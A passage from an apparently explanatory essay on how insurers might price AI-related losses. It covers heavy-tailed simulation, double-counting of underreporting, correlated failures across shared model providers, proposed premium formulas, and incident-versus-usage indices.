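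The annual total varies widely by chance alone. Even if the analyst knew that ξ was 0.8 and that the true average was eight losses a year, the capped annual total would have a standard deviation of $28 million around a mean of $42 million.

All losses in a simulated year must share the same parameters. If the simulation drew a new ξ for each loss, high and low values would partly cancel out and bad years would look too rare. Using only the best estimates of the parameters also causes errors. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* gives an example in which this still biased the estimated 1-in-1,000-year loss by about 10% after 40 years of data.

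With heavy tails, the average of the simulated years can be meaningless. If ξ has an estimate of 0.8 and a standard error of 0.28, about 24% of the draws will be 1 or higher. The mean is infinite in those years, so the overall mean is infinite. The computer will still print a finite average, but that average will tend to grow as the analyst adds simulated years. It is better to report the median and the totals for bad years, as bank analysts do. *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009), for instance, uses a similar simulation to find the loss that a bank should exceed in only one year in 1,000.

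### Correcting for underreporting twice

Step 2 already corrects for underreporting, because it multiplies the exposure by p. An analyst who also divides the count by p corrects twice. With p at 0.5, eight recorded losses a year would become 32 instead of 16.

The mistake is harder to spot when the two corrections come from different sources. Banks often record only losses above a threshold. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) estimates the total number from the fitted distribution:

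all losses per year = recorded losses per year / (1 − share of losses below the threshold)

If the fitted distribution implies that 80% of losses are below the threshold, eight recorded losses a year become an estimated 40 in total. An audit of the same record might find that it contains only 20% of all losses, because it leaves out the small ones. Dividing 40 by 0.2 would correct for the same missing losses twice and give 200. An analyst can avoid this by writing down which missing losses each correction is meant to restore.

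### Using one multiplier for all sizes

The worked example assumes that every loss has the same chance of being recorded. Suppose instead that the record contains half of the losses between $1 million and $10 million and all of the larger ones. At ξ = 0.8, about one of the eight losses recorded each year is above $10 million, so only the other seven need to be doubled to correct for underreporting.

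| | No cap | Capped at $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling all losses | $136 million | $83 million |
| Doubling only those below $10 million | $88 million | $62 million |

The single multiplier overstates the mean annual loss by 54% without the cap and by 34% with it.

### When one model fails everywhere

The simulation draws each loss independently, but many AI products depend on the same models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) consider a failure that has a 1% chance of happening in a year and costs $50,000 per customer. The table compares two versions of that risk for an insurer with a million customers. In the first, each customer has a separate 1% chance of failure, while the second has a 1% chance of a failure that affects all customers at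 once.

| | Independent failures | Simultaneous failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean annual cost | $500 million | $500 million |
| Standard deviation | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Cost in most years | $490–510 million | Nothing |
| Cost in a 1-in-1,000 year | $515 million | $50 billion |

An insurer that charged each customer $550 would almost certainly make a profit in the first case. In the second, it would make a profit in 99 years out of 100 and owe about 90 times its annual premiums in the other year.

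More customers don't help when failures are simultaneous. Xu and colleagues prove that as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

q × (1 − q) × (μ₁ − μ₀)²

where q is the chance of a shared failure, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average claims with and without one. Here q is 0.01, μ₁ is $50,000 and μ₀ is zero, so the standard deviation of the average claim stays near $5,000 however many customers the insurer has. If the insurer's assets can't cover a shared failure, its chance of ruin is at least q.

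Even a small amount of shared risk can cause this problem. If nine-tenths of the risk were independent and one-tenth shared, the mean would still be $500 million, but there would be a 0.1% chance each year of a $50 billion loss. There would be a 99% chance of seeing no shared failure in ten years of claims, so the customers would probably look independent.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that providers run several families of models and that most developers keep a backup with another provider. This should help with outages, which are obvious, but less with a flaw that makes a model give plausible but wrong answers, because nobody would know to switch. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who has said that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but can't readily price a model provider's mistake that hits many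 companies at once.

Pooling can fail even for independent losses if their mean is infinite. In that case, *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* advises holding a single risk instead of spreading the same amount across several. The proof covers losses with the same tail parameter, and the paper conjectures that the result also holds when the parameters differ.

### Pricing without a claims history

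*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a formula that insurers could use before they have enough AI claims:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × shared-failure loading) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity estimates come from incident data, the cost of similar failures that didn't involve AI, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail badly. Probability comes from tests under normal conditions, and exposure ideally comes from the customer's measured AI use. Suppose an agent performs 2 million tasks a year and causes one severe failure per million tasks, at an average cost of $200,000. The expected annual loss is $400,000. Successively applying a 20% discount for good safeguards, a 50% surcharge for working in finance and a 25% loading for shared failures brings this to $600,000. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is about $667,000.

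The formula is a sensible list of what an insurer needs to know, but it has two weaknesses. If the tests include the system's safeguards, the measured failure rate already reflects them, so a further discount counts them twice. The loading for shared failures is a single number, and the report gives no method for calculating it, though it says uncertainty is greatest there.

Many of the report's authors have a commercial interest in its conclusions. The corresponding author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, for Aon, or for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose customers would find AI easier to adopt if they could insure it. Some are academics, and the report says that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

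*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* prices AI losses in a simulation. Its premiums include a factor of 2.56 for extreme losses, which comes from an assumed multiplier of 12 and an assumed weight of 0.13 (1 + 12 × 0.13). The sensitivity analysis varies the overall scale of losses and the general price level by about 10% in either direction but keeps the multiplier fixed, even though it is one of the assumptions most likely to matter.

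Xu and colleagues assume a distribution of losses for each type of work and compare its scale with 31 public cases, which they call anchors. The losses in these cases range from $812, which Air Canada owed a customer after its chatbot gave wrong information, to a projected $2.3 billion from a cyberattack on the payment company Change Healthcare. Most of the cases didn't involve modern AI. Xu and colleagues rightly use them only to check the size of losses, not how often losses occur, because famous disasters are a very unrepresentative sample.

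The anchors don't show that the assumed tails are right. For financial work, Xu and colleagues use a lognormal distribution with a mean loss of $501,000. One of their anchors is the $460 million that the trading firm Knight Capital lost in 2012 because of faulty software. Under the assumed distribution, only about one claim in 17 million would be that large. The distribution may be reasonable for small customers, but it probably understates the risk at large trading firms.

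Expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 loss labels from the study unchanged, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't validate the dollar amounts. Their more useful result is that premiums covered claims and administrative costs in 79.8% of simulated periods when each premium included a charge equal to the average of the worst 5% of losses, compared with 4.5% under a simpler formula. However, fewer customers bought insurance at the higher price.

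### Comparing incidents with usage

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also tries to measure whether AI is becoming safer per use. Trout's company built two indices for 2023 to 2025. The incident index averages four series: AIID entries about generative AI, lawsuits, and the enforcement figures, such as banned accounts, that OpenAI and Anthropic each publish. The usage index averages five series, including ChatGPT's weekly users and companies' spending on AI models, which has double weight. Each series with data for 2023 starts at 1 in that year.

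By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. The company checked this result by leaving out one series at a time, and the ratio still fell every time, to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. With two series left out, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases. In the other case, which left out both AIID and the lawsuits, the incident index rose to 146 because the remaining series had little or no data for 2023.

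These checks show that no single series drives the result, but they can't detect a bias that several series share, such as a change in the reporting probability. According to the report, underreporting to AIID may be growing as AI failures become routine. If the reporting probability halved, the failure rate fell by about 60% instead of 80%. The reporting probability would have had to fall to a fifth of its earlier value to explain the whole decline. The estimates for chatbots and self-harm suggested instead that AIID recorded a growing share of harmful conversations, in which case the failure rate would have fallen by more than 80%.

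The index also combines very different things. A banned account may be a harm that the company prevented, and users may double their messages without taking greater risks. The only comparison within one company covers a single year. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. The report says the data support a direction but not a firm conclusion, which seems right.

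A lower failure rate doesn't necessarily mean lower losses. The report argues that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If failures per use fell by 80% while the mean loss rose fivefold, the expected loss per use would stay the same.

### How well have insurers priced new risks before?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews how insurers priced earlier risks with little data. Trout discloses that he works for an AI insurer and states that the company didn't fund the research.

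The best case for using insurance premiums to estimate rare accident rates is nuclear power. According to a 1981 study, insurers' premiums implied one serious reactor accident per 400 years of operation. A 1975 US government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' figure was closer. But the 1981 study came two years after Three Mile Island, so the premiums may already have reflected that accident.

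The evidence on cyber insurance is weaker. In 2017, the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out 32.4% of their premiums. Trout takes this as a sign of good pricing, but also says that ratios below 40% suggest overpricing. He attributes a sharp rise in payouts in 2020 and 2021 to a failure to foresee the pandemic, not to poor cyber pricing. The distinction is reasonable, but the insurers still lost the money. They also relied on exclusions and caps, so their record provides little information about losses above those caps.

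A good record can be misleading, as insurers found with terrorism. Before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks then cost them $32.5 billion, and O'Hare Airport in Chicago soon had to pay more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. Trout concludes that insurers price risks fairly well once they have recognised them, but fail before then. Insurers now recognise the risk of shared model failures, but they can't be sure they have thought of every way AI could cause a large loss.

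### Does AI change too fast for actuarial models?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that a model fitted to last year's claims describes systems that few people still use, because the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work Trout discusses, argue from the history of cyber insurance that pricing the risk of an individual AI company will be very difficult. They still expect insurers to set roughly accurate prices from simple facts such as the size of a company's operations and the sector that uses its products.

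Trout replies that such crude prices are enough to control insurers' losses, and that insurers can also require basic protections before offering cover. This worked tolerably well for cyber insurance. He concedes that crude prices give companies less reason to be careful, since a careful company pays about as much as a careless one of the same size.

Both sides are partly right, because the inputs to the calculation change at different speeds. The legal cost of a data breach or a defamatory statement is probably much the same whether a person or a chatbot caused it, so older claims are still useful for estimating severity. Failure rates can change with every model update, and exposure can change even faster. The usage index grew about 4.4-fold a year. If a customer's use grew steadily at that pace, an annual premium that assumed no growth would cover less than half of the year's actual use.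 Insurers can largely fix this by charging for measured use, as some car insurers do. Changes in the tail are much harder to track, because a new system may be in use for only a few months, and a loss that happens once in ten years will probably not occur in that time.
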